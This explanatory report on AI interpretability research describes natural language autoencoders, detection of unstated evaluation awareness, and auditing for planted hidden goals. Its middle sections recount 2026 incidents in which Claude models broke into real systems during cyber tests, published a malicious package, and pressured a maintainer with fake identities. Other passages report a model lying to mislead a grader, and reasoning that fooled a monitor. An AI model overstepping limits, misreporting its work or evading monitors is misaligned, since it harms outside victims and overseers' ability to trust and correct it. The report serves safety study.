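Anthropic had not fully solved the problem of models recognizing tests when it released Claude Haiku 4.5. According to a passage of the model's system card quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, Anthropic left out full results from tests involving blackmail, attempted murder and framing someone for a crime. Haiku 4.5 often said that it was being tested, and Anthropic expected it to know this even when it didn't say so.

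### How a natural language autoencoder works

Researchers can only steer against a concept they already suspect. A natural language autoencoder describes activations without being told what to look for, whereas an activation oracle needs a question. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, introduced the method at Anthropic in May 2026. It uses two language models, both of which start as copies of the model under study. One, the verbaliser, turns an activation into text. The other, the reconstructor, turns the text back into an activation. Each round of training has four steps:

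1. The researchers run the original model on a piece of text and record an activation from one of its middle or later layers.
2. They insert the activation into a fixed prompt for the verbaliser, in the place where a token would normally go, and the verbaliser writes several descriptions of it.
3. The reconstructor reads each description, without seeing the original text or activation, and produces its best guess at the activation.
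4. The researchers measure the error. They adjust the reconstructor to make its guesses more accurate, and use reinforcement learning to make the verbaliser favour descriptions that led to good guesses.

If **h** is the original activation and **ĥ** is the reconstruction, the error is the squared distance between them:

error = |**h** − **ĥ**|²

For example, if **h** is (0.6, 0.8) and **ĥ** is (0.8, 0.6), the error is 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.08. The researchers compare the average error with the error they would get by guessing the average activation every time:

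share of variance explained = 1 − average error / error from guessing the average

If guessing the average gives an error of 0.4 and the autoencoder's error is 0.12, the autoencoder explains 70% of the variance. The autoencoders in the paper explained between 60% and 80%.

The idea is that if another model can rebuild an activation from its description, the description must contain a lot of information about that activation. But the training doesn't reward descriptions for being true or even readable, so the two models could develop a private code. In early experiments, some autoencoders did produce garbled text while their reconstruction scores rose.

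To avoid this, the researchers first trained both models on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5. They gave Opus a piece of text and asked what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of it. The verbaliser therefore started with a readable style, but it may also have learned Opus's assumptions about how language models think.

The researchers checked for a private code by paraphrasing the descriptions, reordering their points and translating them into French. If the information had been hidden in particular words or their order, these changes should have made reconstruction much worse. They made it only slightly worse, so the reconstructor seems to rely mostly on what the descriptions mean.

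During training, the descriptions also became more informative on five tests in which the researchers knew something about what the activations should contain. Some gains were small, such as a rise from 83% to 86% on one classification test for the Claude Opus 4.6 autoencoder. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that a language model given the original text would probably do well on all five tests, so these results show that training works but not that the autoencoder is necessary.

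### What it found in Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic used the method in its audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before releasing the model. In one investigation, researchers studied an early version that sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case, it replied in Russian to a user who had mentioned vodka. The autoencoder's descriptions referred to Russian well before the model started writing in it and even before the word "vodka" appeared. The model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne".

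The descriptions suggested that the model had fixated on the idea that the user's first language was Russian. The researchers found the same pattern in four other transcripts, each involving a different language. They suspected that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with a reply left in its original language, and they later found such examples in the training data. This is strong corroboration because the faulty data existed independently of the autoencoder.

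In another case, a user asked Opus 4.6 to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool. The correct answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The autoencoder's descriptions suggested that the model had worked out the answer before using the tool, then relied on its own result. Deception appeared in the descriptions only at the point where the model wrote its answer, so the researchers concluded that it had noticed the discrepancy but had not planned to deceive the user.

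The researchers tested the hypothesis from the autoencoder with circuit tracing, a slower, mechanistic method. They used an attribution graph, which estimates how SAE features influence an answer. The graph supported the hypothesis, showing that the model had calculated an answer ending in 91 while reading the question, and that this influenced the final answer more than the tool's result did.

The reconstructor can also turn an edited description into a steering vector. In one experiment, Opus 4.6's instructions contained a formula that rewarded even numbers, and a user asked for an odd number. The model nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, though it appeared in the autoencoder's descriptions. The researchers changed "rewarded" to "penalised" in the descriptions, converted both versions into activations and steered the model with the difference. The model then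 gave odd numbers more often than when steered with a random vector.

This is causal evidence that the description captured something the model was using. But the behaviour changed with small details of the prompt, and the researchers could not reproduce it in the version of the model available to customers. A similar experiment with a rhyming poem, in which they replaced references to a rabbit with references to a mouse, worked only about half the time.

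An audit of another model, Claude Mythos Preview, found a case closer to misalignment. During training, the model was told not to use macros in a task. It used one anyway and added a line to its script stating that it had not. According to the autoencoder's descriptions, the model was thinking about a grader and regarded the false line as a way to mislead it. The model's written output did not include this reasoning. A person reading the script could have spotted the lie, so the autoencoder mainly added evidence about the motive.

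These cases show that the tool can suggest useful explanations, but not that investigators would have missed them otherwise. When Karvonen and colleagues described four published cases of this kind to older Claude models, the models usually guessed the cause without any activation data. Finding the faulty translations helped Anthropic, but an engineer who saw Russian replies to English prompts might also have checked the training data for mismatched languages.

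### Measuring awareness that a model doesn't state

The autoencoder may be more valuable when a model recognises a test but does not say so. When Anthropic gave Opus 4.6 a blackmail test like the one described earlier for Haiku 4.5, the model did not attempt blackmail, and its written reasoning did not mention a test. But one of the autoencoder's descriptions referred to "a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

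To turn this kind of evidence into a measurement, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues picked 50 random tokens from a model's replies in each transcript, generated a description for each token, and had a language model judge whether any description indicated that the model was aware of being tested. They flagged a transcript if at least one description did. Two of the researchers graded 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the judge on 97% of them.

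The researchers couldn't observe what the model believed, so they changed the situation in ways that should make the model more or less suspicious and checked whether the measurement changed too.

- They compared tests with real use. The measurement flagged 2 of 50 transcripts from Anthropic's internal use of Claude Code, a programming tool, and both of these were conversations about designing tests. The rate was above 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, including 7 in which the model never said that it was being tested.
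- They steered the model towards or away from evaluation awareness. On all six evaluations in the main experiment, the measured awareness rose or fell as expected.
- They rewrote prompts from 11 evaluations to make them more realistic. For example, they turned an exam question about a chemical compound into a message from someone who had just made it in a laboratory. Measured awareness fell or stayed the same on all 11, though several of the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

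The steering result also gives some support to the earlier Sonnet 4.5 work, because it shows that vectors made from contrasting prompts can change a separate measure of awareness. However, the two measures share a weakness, because steering could make the autoencoder write more about tests simply by adding the concept of testing to the activations, even if the model's beliefs hadn't changed. The realistic prompts avoid this problem because they don't change the activations directly.

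The percentages are hard to interpret. If the judge wrongly flagged one description in a thousand, it would wrongly flag about 5% of transcripts, because it reads 50 descriptions from each. The method also missed awareness in the blackmail test, where it flagged fewer transcripts than the number in which the model openly said it suspected a test. This was partly because the 50 tokens covered so little of each long reply, but the suspicion was missing even from descriptions of tokens next to those statements. The researchers recommend using the measurement only to compare tests or conditions.

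They also acknowledge that simpler methods might work, such as asking the model whether the transcript came from an evaluation or training a linear probe to detect evaluation awareness. The researchers prefer the autoencoder to asking because the question itself might make the model suspicious, and a deceptive model could lie. These reasons are sensible, and the study supports using the autoencoder to detect unstated awareness. But without a comparison, it doesn't show that the autoencoder works better than the simpler methods.

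### An auditing game without the training data

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues compared tools in a test where they knew the answer. They used the model from the 2025 auditing game. That model's training documents described a fictional Oxford study that listed 52 biases in reward models, and the model had learned to exploit 47 of them.

An agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 investigated the model with different combinations of tools. To succeed, the agent had to show that the model knew about the biases as a documented phenomenon, not just that it put chocolate in its recipes.

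With the autoencoder, the agent could succeed without access to the training data. In a typical successful run, it asked for a recipe, noticed the chocolate, and applied the autoencoder to the reply. Some of the descriptions the autoencoder produced linked the chocolate to known biases in reward models. In separate checks, the descriptions sometimes named the fictional Oxford study. The autoencoder also improved the agent's results when the agent could search all of the model's training data.

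The SAE did not reliably help in either condition. It had features for individual biases, such as chocolate in recipes, but not for the broader idea that connected them. Trenton Bricken and colleagues had earlier found that an SAE helped agents with this model only if the SAE's training data included the documents about the fictional study. This weakens the original auditing game as evidence for SAEs, because developers auditing a real model would not know which documents to include.

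This is the best evidence so far that a natural language autoencoder can help find a hidden goal, and it comes from a comparison with other tools. But the test favoured the autoencoder in some ways:

- The researchers applied it to a layer where earlier work had already found a feature for reward-model bias. An autoencoder trained on a later layer did not reveal the general idea.
- They adjusted the grading rules to give credit for evidence from the model's internals, which the earlier rules had undervalued. This was reasonable, but the people making the adjustment had also developed the tool.
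- The model had a planted goal, which may be easier to detect than misalignment that arises by accident.

A simple search also did very well when the agent could see only the documents from the first stage of training. The agent often searched for "reward model" and found the fictional study almost immediately, and the autoencoder didn't help further. The agent did worse when it could also search data from later stages, because it spent most of its time on that data. Developers normally have their own training data, so the autoencoder's advantage depends partly on how well an investigator searches that data.

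### Invented explanations and high costs

The autoencoder's output often contains false claims about the text a model is reading. For a passage about Korean historical records, the output included a source that the passage did not mention. Researchers can easily find such errors by checking the passage, but they have no text to check when the output attributes a made-up motive to the model.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for signs that a statement was reliable. General statements about a topic were more often true than specific details, and a statement was more likely to be true if it appeared in the descriptions of several nearby tokens. They also found that removing a true statement from a description harmed the reconstruction more, on average, than removing a false one, but the results varied too much to identify individual false statements. Further training did not make false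 statements less common.

The researchers derived these rules from statements about the text and did not test them on statements about a model's beliefs or motives. Repetition may be less reassuring for those statements, because if the verbaliser tends to describe hackers as making excuses, it could repeat the mistake for every token in a hacking transcript.

The verbaliser is also a language model, so it can infer things the activation doesn't contain. A linear probe is much less able to do this.

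The autoencoder writes about 500 tokens to describe a single activation, so using it on every token would take a lot of compute. The researchers consider this impractical for transcripts longer than about 10,000 tokens. Training an autoencoder for Gemma 3 27B took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors. Investigators can use the autoencoder on selected parts of a transcript, but they first need a way to select them.

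### The 2026 cyber incidents

In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into real computer systems during cybersecurity evaluations. The evaluations were supposed to run in simulated networks without internet access, but a configuration error had left the models connected. In September, Anthropic published a detailed assessment of the three known cases and a fourth it had since discovered.

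The most serious case involved Claude Mythos 5. The model had to break into a fictional company's system, and it tried publishing a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository for Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed the package, and one leaked login details that the model used to enter a real company's database. Throughout, the model repeatedly wrote that the internet it was using was simulated.

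Anthropic had at first accepted this explanation. To test it, the researchers read the model's reasoning, questioned the model at different points in the transcript, and reran parts of the transcript with edited evidence. They also examined the model's activations with a natural language autoencoder and the template lens, which measures how closely an activation resembles those that usually come before a particular word.

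| Method | What it showed about Mythos 5 |
|---|---|
| Reading its reasoning | It clearly treated new evidence as a sign of the real internet after only 1% of its actions |
| Showing the same evidence to separate copies | They judged 79% of it to come from real systems |
| Asking about possible harm | It admitted the possibility 27% of the time when told its answer was private, and 13% otherwise |
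| Adding evidence that the internet was real | At one point, this raised the share of runs in which it said the target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but it continued about as often |
| Stating plainly that the target was real | It never uploaded the package by its original route, though in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated alternative |
| Describing its activations | In 19% of the steps where it called the environment simulated, the autoencoder indicated that it was real |

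The first five rows are all black-box evidence, and they were enough for Anthropic to change its account. They show that the model could recognise real systems when it saw the evidence in isolation, but interpreted the same evidence differently while pursuing its task, and that only an unambiguous statement stopped it.

The activations provided weaker evidence on a different question, whether the model internally represented doubt about what it wrote. The 19% in the last row represents 44 of 234 steps. With the template lens, words such as "probably" and "perhaps" registered at 11.6% of the positions in sentences that called the environment simulated, compared with 8.2% in similar text. Both results are consistent with hidden doubt, but Anthropic gave a matched comparison only for the template-lens result, and the autoencoder's output may have included its own inferences about what was real.

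The autoencoder also produced descriptions of the model making excuses. These descriptions appeared consistently in 103 of 2,430 answers in which Mythos 5 said that its actions were harmless and its environment simulated. One referred to "building a justification for continuing". Anthropic pointed out that this could simply be an accurate summary of the answer, since the model was explaining why it should continue. Anthropic called the white-box evidence inconclusive on its own and said that it put more trust in the model's written reasoning and answers to questions.

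The evidence was slightly better for a second model, which Anthropic used only for internal research. It also attacked real systems after concluding that it was in a replica of the internet. In 210 answers, it wrote that it would not proceed against a real target and then continued anyway. The autoencoder consistently described only 10 of these answers as rationalisation. However, the researchers found no reliable sign of rationalisation in answers where the model accepted that the targets were real and stopped, which makes a false alarm less likely.

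In the third case, rerunning the situation with one piece of evidence changed at a time was enough to show which belief explained Claude Opus 4.7's behavior, without anyone having to interpret an activation. The model had identified its target as a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. It acted against the company's website in about 69% of reruns of the original situation. More evidence that the company was real made almost no difference, but the rate fell to about 23% with a notice on the system that access was not permitted, and to 0% with a note from the operator prohibiting it.

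The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) investigated another incident involving Mythos 5. In a July 2026 test, the model was supposed to retrieve information from a simulated network. After failing, it submitted malicious code to a real project on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and created fake identities to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. The attempt failed. In its first account, AISI said it could not yet be certain when the model understood that its actions were real.

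AISI published its follow-up on 23 October. According to The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*, the researchers gave the model a summary of its actions so far and then either let it continue or asked whether continuing would cause harm. They repeatedly edited the summary to make clear that the target was a real person unconnected to the test, but the model attacked just as often. It sometimes agreed that an attack would be harmful and then carried it out. It also wrongly described real targets as simulated, but never simulated ones as real.

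Anthropic published its own analysis of the incident on the same day. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that when Anthropic replayed the transcript from a particular point, Mythos 5 started the attack in 83% of runs, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models. The comparison shows that the situation did not make the attack inevitable.

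These findings came from black-box evidence, namely replays, questions and written reasoning. Such evidence can establish that a model ignores warnings, but is less able to show whether the model believes its own excuses. White-box tools might eventually answer that question, but they did not settle it in Anthropic's September assessment.

### When written reasoning misleads

A model's written reasoning can mislead the systems that monitor it, which gives investigators another reason to want better white-box tools. Anthropic tested whether one of its monitors, a language model that reads transcripts afterwards, would have caught the PyPI attack. The monitor flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to conclude that everything was simulated. When the researchers removed the reasoning and left only the messages, actions and results, the monitor flagged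 about 50%.

AISI raised a similar concern after its own investigation. According to Punto Informatico's *Claude Mythos 5*, AISI warned that a model's faulty reasoning can make harmful actions look harmless, which weakens any safety measure that depends on reading that reasoning. This can happen even when the reasoning is not deliberately deceptive, because a monitor can accept the same faulty reasoning the model acted on.

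Anthropic cites tests in the Mythos 5 system card as evidence that models do not always write down everything they are thinking. *Excerpts and Notes on Mythos Model Card* describes tests of an earlier model in the same family, Claude Mythos Preview. The model had to continue work that already contained small attempts to undermine research. The final version continued these attempts in 7% of cases, compared with 3% for Opus 4.6. When it did so, it was also much more likely to produce output that did not match its written reasoning.

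Training can make this worse if the reward depends on the reasoning, just as rewarding low probe scores can make a probe unreliable. Developers therefore try to keep the reasoning out of the reward. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* criticises Anthropic for repeatedly failing to do this. It warns that investigators might then mistake deliberate misbehaviour for an accident, and that later models trained on the misleading reasoning could inherit the habit. It also notes that Anthropic's risk report does not rely much on being able to monitor written reasoning.

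Reading a model's reasoning is still useful. It was one of the main sources of evidence in both incident investigations, and Anthropic's monitor flagged the attack by Opus 4.7. But comparisons between white-box tools and chain-of-thought monitors could change as models develop, so a probe that does no better than a monitor today might be worth keeping in case the reasoning becomes less informative.

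In the PyPI case, Anthropic made its monitor far more sensitive to the attack by hiding the model's misleading reasoning from it. A white-box tool is therefore not necessarily the best alternative when a model's reasoning is misleading. A fair test of a probe or an autoencoder should compare it with a monitor that sees only the model's actions and with one that also sees its reasoning.

### Independent checks

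Most of the evidence on released models comes from Anthropic's tests of its own tools on its own models. Outside researchers can't repeat the Opus 4.6 audit because they don't have the model's weights. Anthropic has released its training code and autoencoders for several open models, so others can test the method independently. Karvonen and colleagues tested this type of tool on open models in their prompt-editing study and found that it did not improve predictions.

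Developers also choose which investigations to publish, so successful case studies don't show how often a tool misled investigators or gave them no useful information. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report some failures, including the blackmail test and the autoencoder that missed the hidden goal's general theme, but no comparable record covers every audit in which Anthropic has used the method.

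An outside investigation could reveal more about the cyber incidents. Anthropic has agreed to give METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, access to transcripts and employees for an initial eight weeks. METR can examine transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, so it is not limited to the examples Anthropic selected.

Anthropic has acknowledged that its audit of Mythos 5 before release did not reveal misalignment as serious as the model later showed. No one had thought to test the model on a cybersecurity exercise that gave mixed signs about whether it was real and that could not be solved within the permitted systems. Better white-box tools alone would not have solved this problem, because they can only read the activations a model produces in the situations auditors give it.

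## Is it still worth trying to reverse-engineer whole networks?

A network's weights are the same in every situation, so developers with a complete account of what the weights compute could predict how a model would behave in untested situations, such as the exercise that Mythos 5 treated as a simulation. Mechanistic interpretability began with roughly this goal. By the end of 2026, the interpretability teams at Google DeepMind and Anthropic had both made it a lower priority.

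### The case for a complete account

Researchers can show that a model contains a mechanism for deception by finding one, but to show that it contains none, they have to know enough about every part of the network to rule each one out. Amodei traces many worries about AI to this difficulty, since developers who don't understand a model's mechanisms can't reliably predict harmful behaviour and struggle to exclude it. He gives the example of jailbreaks, which developers now discover only when somebody finds a prompt that works. If they could see how the model handles such prompts, they might be able to block all of them systematically.

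Amodei's own figures suggest this was still far away in April 2025. He guessed that even a small model contains a billion concepts. If Claude 3 Sonnet contained that many, an auditor who searched all 30 million of its known features for signs of deception would have covered 3% of its concepts. The auditor would also have to examine the circuits that connect the features, and Amodei expected a model to contain millions of circuits.

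Amodei writes that interpretability is not "an all-or-nothing matter", because every advance makes it easier to diagnose a model's problems. He hopes for a brain scan for models that would probably find a fault if a model had one. Developers would use it as doctors do, first to diagnose a problem and then to check whether the treatment had worked.

A clean scan should reassure developers less the more faults the scan would miss. Suppose one model in ten has a hidden aim, and a scan finds 60% of hidden aims without raising false alarms. After a clean scan, the chance that the model has one falls from 10% to about 4%. If the scan found 99% of hidden aims, it would fall to about 0.1%. Developers can't yet do this calculation for a real model, because they know the detection rates of their tools mainly from planted behaviours. With a near-complete account of the network, they would depend less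 on such estimates.

Supporters also argue that understanding may take a long time to become useful. *The Beauty of Something Grown*, an essay from October 2026, compares neural networks to steam engines, which people used long before anyone knew why they worked. Attempts to explain the engines eventually led to thermodynamics. In a smaller example from interpretability, researchers adopted SAEs because they wanted to know why individual neurons were so hard to interpret, and years later OpenAI got its early warning of emergent misalignment from an SAE.

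Neither example shows that the understanding will arrive in time. Amodei would "bet strongly" on a reliable scan within five to ten years, but he thought extremely capable AI might exist by 2026 or 2027.

### The case against

Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argued the opposite a month after Amodei's essay, in AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025). They doubt that anyone can compress a large model into an explanation a person could understand. The weights of an advanced model fill terabytes, while a paragraph takes up about a kilobyte, a billionth of a terabyte. If a description that short captured what the model does, developers could presumably build a vastly smaller model to do the same job. Hendrycks and Hiscott quote a 2018 interview in which the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton similarly said that if simple rules were enough to recognise pedestrians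 in images, programmers would have solved the problem long ago.

One reply is that nobody needs to understand the whole explanation at once. Engineers maintain programs with millions of lines of code by looking up the part they need, and AI agents could search an explanation too long for any person to read. The network that learned modular addition also shows that a large set of weights can sometimes have a short description, although that network performed only one narrow task.

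Edge cases are a harder problem. Researchers can shorten an explanation by leaving out rare exceptions, but Hendrycks and Hiscott point out that risks often arise in those cases. Supporters of reverse-engineering can't easily dismiss this, because those risks are why they want a complete explanation. They could reply that researchers only need to show that nothing dangerous happens in the rare cases, not explain each one. But it is unclear how researchers could show this for a large language model without first explaining most of them.

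Hendrycks and Hiscott also compare AI models to other complex systems. Meteorologists don't predict the weather by following every molecule, and few psychologists explain a decision neuron by neuron. The analogy is useful but incomplete, because researchers can record every number in a neural network, change any of them and run the same input again, which nobody can do with the atmosphere or a brain. This makes experiments much easier, but the results may still not form a pattern people can understand. Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of the field, said in 2024 that he didn't expect anyone ever to interpret what happens inside neural networks, for fundamental reasons. According to Xataka's *El miedo a la IA nace de nuestra incapacidad para entender*, he hoped instead that developers could get AI systems to reach answers through steps people can interpret.

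The last part of the case is the field's record, in which Hendrycks and Hiscott found "roughly nonexistent" returns after more than a decade. Besides saliency maps and SAEs, they cite two studies of language models:

- In 2021, researchers looked for the sentences that most strongly activated a neuron in the model BERT and found a convincing pattern. When they used a different collection of text, the pattern disappeared and the neuron responded most strongly to other kinds of sentence.
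- In 2023, DeepMind researchers spent months on Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, and found a group of components that seemed to carry out one particular task. The components did less well when the researchers slightly changed the format of the task.

This verdict was harsh even in May 2025 and now looks too harsh for interpretability as a whole. Since then, researchers have used probes to catch sabotage by agents and penalized one direction in the activations to stop a model from becoming sycophantic. But none of this work required a full account of the network. It is closer to representation engineering, the concept-based approach Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend, in which researchers find the activation pattern for a property such as honesty and strengthen or weaken it. Hendrycks helped develop the approach, so he was not a neutral judge, but the later results mostly support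 him. The approach could still miss an aim that nobody had thought to look for.

### Superposition

The best-known technical obstacle to a full account is superposition. *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity*, a 2023 introduction to the subject, illustrates it with two neurons that represent five concepts. Each concept has its own combination of activations. Suppose the network spaces the five combinations evenly around a circle, and three of them are these:

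| Concept | First neuron | Second neuron |
|---|---|---|
| Dog | 1 | 0 |
| Apple | 0.31 | 0.95 |
| Heart | −0.81 | 0.59 |

Later parts of the network can score each concept with a dot product, as a probe would. If a text mentions only a dog, the activations are (1, 0). Dog then scores 1, apple 0.31 and heart −0.81, which makes it easy to identify the concept that is present.

If the text mentions a dog and a heart, the two combinations add up to (0.19, 0.59). Dog and heart now score only 0.19 each, while apple, which the text doesn't mention, scores 0.62. Superposition therefore works well only when few concepts are active at once. Language usually meets this condition, because any one passage involves a tiny fraction of the concepts a model represents.

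A researcher who watched only the second neuron would see it respond to both apples and hearts. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic because it has several meanings. They hoped SAEs would recover the separate directions and so give them a list of the network's true parts.

The list has proved unreliable. According to *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, teams that mapped the same model got different results, and features were vaguer than their labels. A feature labelled "God" might respond to any text that was faintly religious or awe-inspiring, and sometimes to text with no apparent connection to religion. *The Beauty of Something Grown* gives as a reason for caution a remark by Chris Olah, who started the field, that much of a network may be "effectively unobservable dark matter". Researchers can't show that they have checked every part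 of a network if they disagree about what the parts are.

### Why Google DeepMind changed course

Google DeepMind's team announced on 1 December 2025 that it had moved from "ambitious reverse-engineering" to what it calls pragmatic interpretability, which means choosing concrete safety problems and measuring progress on proxy tasks. It was disappointed with the progress of the ambitious work, including its own, and gave four main technical reasons for thinking that a near-complete account was still far out of reach:

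- SAEs reproduce a model's activations with a significant error, which shows no sign of going away. A dangerous mechanism could lie in the part they leave out.
- Superposition can extend across layers, so researchers may be unable to recover a concept from any single layer.
- Networks can repair themselves. When researchers switch off one component, others may take over some of its work, which makes causal tests hard to interpret.
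- Models increasingly work as agents. They choose each token partly at random, call outside tools and continue for many turns.

Self-repair is a problem because it can distort causal tests, which are the main evidence for a mechanism. Suppose a component adds 5 to the score of the correct answer. If another component adds 4 when the first is removed, the score falls by only 1, and researchers conclude that the first component hardly matters. Scale is also a problem with agents, because an agent that writes 10,000 tokens has run its network 10,000 times, and even a perfect explanation of one run would cover only one step.

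Google DeepMind's team was also responding to the chance to study safety problems that researchers could previously only imagine, since recent models show behaviour such as evaluation awareness and cheating on tasks. The team wants its work to be useful within about ten years and particularly values results within two to five, in case very advanced AI arrives that soon. It accepts that researchers who are confident of having much longer may not share its urgency.

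The team behind the announcement can't rule out that full reverse-engineering would succeed with more time and money, and it calls this "one bet among several". But it claims that an additional researcher would probably do more good by working on a practical task. The team also still considers SAEs useful for discovering things nobody expected. For example, they revealed features that indicate whether a model knows anything about a particular person or thing.

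The team would also welcome a complicated method from reverse-engineering if it did better on a real task. It objects to judging ambitious research by measures internal to that research, such as how accurately an SAE reconstructs activations. It agrees that its new programme is no longer mechanistic interpretability in the classic sense, but doesn't think the name matters. It argues that people who learned to reverse-engineer networks also learned to work with a model's internals and test explanations of its behaviour, and that these skills are just as useful elsewhere.

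### Why Anthropic followed

Anthropic's team had been the most prominent supporter of trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) announced on 3 December that the team's priorities had "shifted substantially" over the past year. He describes the original programme as an attempt to understand networks fully by breaking them into interpretable components and describing how those work together. The team now focuses more on research it expects to help with AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

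Google DeepMind had stressed the disappointing progress of the older research, while Lindsey puts more weight on Anthropic's urgent need for usable tools. The company has to investigate real incidents, such as the attacks on outside computer systems, which often depends on knowing what a model was "thinking" when it acted. Anthropic also expects black-box methods to become less informative. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor than that of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

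These are good reasons to want better white-box monitors, but they don't settle whether anyone should try to reverse-engineer a whole network. If a model stops writing down its plans, a probe that detects them would be enough for many purposes, even if nobody knew how the model had formed them.

Lindsey's team still does basic science. It studies how models think and how they generalise from their training, and it is exploring descriptions at different levels of abstraction. Anthropic's June 2026 collection of preliminary results also included a new kind of SAE, so work on breaking activations into components continued while priorities were changing.

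The two decisions aren't independent evidence, because the main example Google DeepMind's team used to explain its new approach was the steering of Claude Sonnet 4.5 by Lindsey's team. The decisions also don't mean that interpretability has become less important at Anthropic, which reported in October 2026 that interpretability methods had become "an important part" of how it assesses a model's alignment. This is progress towards Amodei's goal for 2027, but the audit that missed the most serious misalignment in Mythos 5 shows that the company was still far from reliably detecting most problems.

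### Are neurons more readable than researchers thought?

Seven weeks before Anthropic's announcement, Nick Cammarata, who helped found the field, argued that reverse-engineering whole networks was more realistic than almost anyone believed. He co-authored *Zoom In*, later started OpenAI's project to interpret neurons automatically, and now works at Goodfire. In his 15 October essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he claims that researchers misread the main evidence for superposition.

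Cammarata returns to the neuron that *Zoom In* made famous for responding to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. He now thinks it detects a pointed V shape, which both contain. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*, the neuron also responds to fox faces and V-shaped flames, while rounded shapes push its activation the other way. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* adds that it responds to pool tables but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell.

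In Cammarata's alternative explanation, which he calls recursive generalisation, a neuron first learns one pattern and then extends it to related cases. One neuron in a language model began by detecting the letters "iy", then responded to "diy", and finally to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last stages would think that the neuron mixed unrelated things. On this account, a network puts concepts together because it treats them as similar, whereas under superposition it puts unrelated concepts together because they seldom occur at the same time.

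Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, quotes another example from the essay. A neuron in an advanced language model responded mostly to "pr", but also to strings of Base64 code and some Bengali text. When Cammarata decoded the strings and translated the Bengali, he found "pr" words there too.

The essay's most striking figures come from a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba. The audit counts neuron "poles" instead of neurons. A neuron's activation can be positive or negative, and each sign is a pole that may have its own meaning.

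| Result of the audit | Share of poles |
|---|---|
| One main job, often with small related offshoots | About 90% |
| Two related jobs | About 7% |
| Not yet understood | About 2–4% |

Cammarata also went back to GPT-2 XL, an early model with 307,200 neurons. In 2023 he could interpret only 1.7% of them. Using modern AI tools, he now estimates that about 70% of a random sample of 500 have one main meaning, according to Hindustan Times. The sample's margin of error is about four percentage points, so chance can't explain the increase, but different tools and a different standard for what counts as one meaning might. Mowshowitz also warns against treating 1.7% and 90% as a before-and-after comparison, since they come from different models.

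If Cammarata is right, researchers could study neurons directly, without an SAE and the error it introduces. He expects the work to get easier over time, because each explained neuron limits what its neighbours could be doing, as in a crossword. Larger models should help too, since their neurons tend to have narrower functions. He suggests that explaining a whole network could be easier than looking for one vague concept such as deception, which probably consists of many smaller parts.

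This would weaken two of Google DeepMind's reasons for changing course, superposition and the error in SAEs. It would do little about self-repair or agents that run their networks thousands of times. Cammarata presents the essay as a working hypothesis, calls his most optimistic conclusion "highly speculative" and promises a technical paper with the details.

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability at Google DeepMind, called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", as IBTimes UK reports. He thinks Cammarata is too loose about what counts as a single meaning, and that several neurons in the essay still look polysemantic. Some people outside the field were far more enthusiastic. Roon, a pseudonymous OpenAI employee, thought the work might be remembered as a major moment in scientific history.

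Nanda's complaint about definitions matters because people are good at finding themes. Cammarata describes one neuron as tracking a sense of righteousness when a bargain works better than the expensive alternative. With descriptions this flexible, someone might find a single theme even in examples from two unrelated neurons. Researchers could measure how often this happens by mixing such examples and asking the same AI tools to describe them. They could also write each description first and then use it to predict how the neuron will respond to new text. That text should come from a different source, because the pattern in BERT disappeared when researchers changed the text collection.

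### Why readable neurons are not enough

Even if the 90% figure holds up under such tests, it only measures how many neurons researchers can describe. Describing neurons does not by itself detect or remove misalignment, so it can't meet this report's standard for usefulness.

One problem is that neurons act in combination. In an example from Nanda, reported by Hindustan Times, a neuron that recognises pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when it is active together with one that represents socks. GPT-2 XL has about 47 billion possible pairs of neurons, and a plan could involve far more than two neurons. Researchers would need to trace circuits to learn how the network uses its neurons together.

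The remaining 2–4% also matters. In a network with a million poles, that is 20,000 to 40,000 poles, easily enough to contain a mechanism for hiding an aim. The edge-case objection also applies to single neurons. The poles that researchers do understand may have small offshoots that a description of the pole's main function leaves out, and a behaviour that appears only once in ten thousand replies could depend on one of them.

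Exame's *Uma nova teoria pode ajudar a decifrar o ‘pensamento’ da IA* (2026) also distinguishes making a network more legible from being able to identify or prevent dangerous behaviour. An auditing game could directly test whether legibility helps identify such behaviour. One group of AI agents would try to find a model's planted aim using descriptions of its active neurons, while other groups would use an SAE or only ordinary chat. If the first group found the aim more often, that would suggest Cammarata's approach is useful, even with an unfinished map of the network.

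### What task-driven research could lose

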